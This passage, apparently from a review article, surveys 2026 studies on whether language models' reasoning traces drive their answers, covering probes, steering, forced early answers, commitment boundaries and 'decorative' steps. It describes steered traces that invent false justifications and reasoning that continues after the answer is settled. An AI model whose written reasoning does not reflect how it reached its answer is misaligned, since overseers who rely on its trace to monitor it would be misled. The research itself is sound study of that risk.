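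In some steered traces, the model invented a reason for the new answer. In one about a sports sentence, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other traces stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues take these traces as evidence that the steering bypassed the written reasoning. But they also steered the tokens of the answer itself, and they acknowledge that this may have just pushed the last word toward "yes" or "no". In a random sample of 200 steered traces, a judge model classified 54 percent as having both wrong facts and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. That looks more like general damage to the model's reasoning than like reasoning toward a chosen answer.

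An answer that is readable early can still change. On Anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, the models changed only 2 to 14 percent of their answers when dots replaced the trace, but 52 to 78 percent when the replacement was a trace implying the opposite answer. The models could usually reach the same answer without the trace, but a different trace could still change it.

The results were weaker for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the study. Its AUC was considerably lower on every task except Anachronisms, and steering did no better than a random direction on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that outcome-reward training makes the answer depend more on the trace. A different intervention did affect reasoning models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes removing the direction corresponding to the answer's token from a model's vectors. On a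 set of logic problems, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 38 percent of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and in up to 55 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The most sensitive layers varied by task.

### Partway through the trace

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced four Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort, to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The ranges below cover these six settings.

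| Task | Questions on which the forced answer never changed | Share of reasoning tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 8–31% | 25–51% |

The paper's headline figure is that Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, changed its answer on only 32 percent of questions. This average over all four tasks depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its forced answer on 81 percent of the mathematics problems. On three harder benchmarks, including recent competition problems, 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning tokens still came after the last change of answer.

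Boppana and colleagues compared what can be inferred about the answer from the network's vectors and from the text. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. To test the text, they had another language model read the trace so far and either name the answer the trace had reached or report that it hadn't reached one. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

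They call reasoning "performative" when the answer can be read from the model's internals well before the text reveals it. They measured this by predicting the answer from the internals and from the text, and comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable from the internals.

| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
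|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and reader | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and reader | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe and reader | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer and reader | 0.33 | 0.19 |

In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe was at least 90 percent confident from the start and never dropped below that. In one of these, the question asked what "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in option B barely moved. In another trace, the probe became 90 percent confident in an answer that fits Python 2, then changed its prediction at about the point where R1 identified the question as being about Python 3.

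On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model. For smaller models fine-tuned on R1's traces, the results on MMLU-Redux looked more like those on a hard test. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

The measurements show that a conclusion was readable inside the network before it appeared in the text. They don't establish that the reasoning was a show put on for the reader, as the word "performative" suggests. A careful person who favors option B but goes through the other three before saying so would produce the same delay.

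A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures. In 33.8 percent of them, the wrong option already ranked first by the middle of the trace and stayed there.

### After the answer has formed

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model needs its trace. It excludes every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, and keeps only those where the full trace raises the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model needs no trace, but they can show which part of a useful trace raises that confidence.

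Scalena and colleagues made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in that answer. The confidence usually jumped at a single sentence rather than rising gradually. In a typical gpt-oss-20b trace, the largest jump was 4.6 times the size of the next largest. They call the sentence with this jump the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23 percent of the trace in Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark.

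Before the boundary, the model often favored other answers with some confidence before switching. Traces with these intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the forced answer stayed the same.

Scalena and colleagues also discarded traces in which two different answers began with the same token. In one Qwen3-14B trace, the answers 49, 420 and 406 all began with "4". Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable token for numeric answers, so some answers they counted as unchanged may have changed.

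In another test on competition problems, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer again.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept: changes up to the boundary | Answer kept: changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later steps have little or no effect on the answer. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because when the researchers altered the first part, they deleted everything after the boundary, which left the model nothing to recover with. When they altered the later part, the correct first part was still there. Even so, wrong numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28 percent of cases at the higher setting. The model was evidently still reading that text, although nothing there changed its answer in the unaltered traces.

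The result also follows partly from the definition. If a late check finds a mistake and the model switches to its final answer, its confidence in that answer jumps at the check or later, so the check falls before the boundary. The remaining text, including all the checks that found nothing wrong, falls after it.

### Single steps and second thoughts

A step can matter even if removing it changes nothing. If a model calculates an answer and then confirms it by another method, either passage may be enough on its own. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice. They alter the numbers in the step while the earlier steps are intact, and again after altering the numbers in the earlier steps too. The score of a step s is

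½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ),

where y is the model's final answer, C stands for the earlier steps, and a prime marks text with altered numbers. The model has to answer immediately after the step.

On competition problems, the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4 percent of the steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent scored above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps decorative, because the model writes them without relying on them.

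The threshold of 0.7 is very strict. A step that completely determines the answer when the earlier steps are intact, but has no effect otherwise, scores only 0.5. More seriously, early steps can hardly score above zero. Suppose a model is adding the primes below 20, which sum to 77, and has written "2, 3, 5, 7, 11" so far. Changing 11 to 12 could make the final total wrong. But a model forced to answer at that point is unlikely to say 77 with either number, so the score is close to zero. In Bogdan and colleagues' tests, forcing early answers undervalued planning steps for the same reason. The share of steps with high scores is therefore a poor estimate of the share that a model needs.

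Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's check of its work can have no effect on its answer. In one example, they altered the numbers before a passage in which the model correctly rechecked its solution, and the model still gave a wrong answer. In another example, it used the check and answered correctly.

Researchers disagree about how much expressions of doubt reveal. *Reasoning Theater* claims in its abstract that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows a large change of belief, but its detailed figures are less clear-cut. In R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking made up 2.0 percent of steps when the probe was confident throughout, less than half the 4.5 percent in the other traces.

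The timing of reconsiderations was also inconsistent. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU-Redux tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while those of gpt-oss-120b tended to come before one. This pattern changed with the length of the window Boppana and colleagues examined. Scalena and colleagues found words such as "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after the commitment boundary. Such a word is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer is still open.

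### Difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that whether a model settles on its answer early depends on how hard the task is, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family matters more. The two studies use different questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped the problems that a model can solve without a trace, which removed most of the easy questions behind the contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. Difficulty largely determines whether a model needs a trace. When it does, how far through the trace the answer is settled depends on how much the model keeps writing after finding it. This extra writing is partly a habit that outcome rewards alone don't discourage.

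The same distinction explains most of the disagreement between Cox et al. and Kudo et al. Judging whether an iPhone belongs in the Second World War takes little more than recall, and the model can combine the relevant facts as it processes the question. In the arithmetic problems, each result depends on an earlier one, and the examples in the prompt showed the model where to work out each result.

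### Idle in hindsight

Reasoning tokens that don't change the answer may still have been worth writing. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90 percent of the time, and a check then corrects 60 percent of the mistakes (these numbers are invented). The check raises accuracy to 96 percent but changes the answer in only 6 percent of traces, so a researcher who forces an answer before and after it will see no change in the other 94 percent. The earlier calculation was still necessary in all of these traces, and the check guarded against mistakes in it.

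The extra reasoning is wasteful only if something can tell in advance which answers don't need checking. Probes can do this to some extent. *Reasoning Theater* reports in its abstract that stopping when the probe is confident saves up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. Its detailed results for R1 show savings of 68 and 50 percent at particular confidence thresholds, both with 97 percent of the original accuracy. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question with Qwen3-4B, with a loss in accuracy of less than 2 percent.

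Stopping early worked less well on long logic puzzles. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on mathematics problems and used it to cut short gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles that require many linked deductions. The probe saved only 6 percent of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent.
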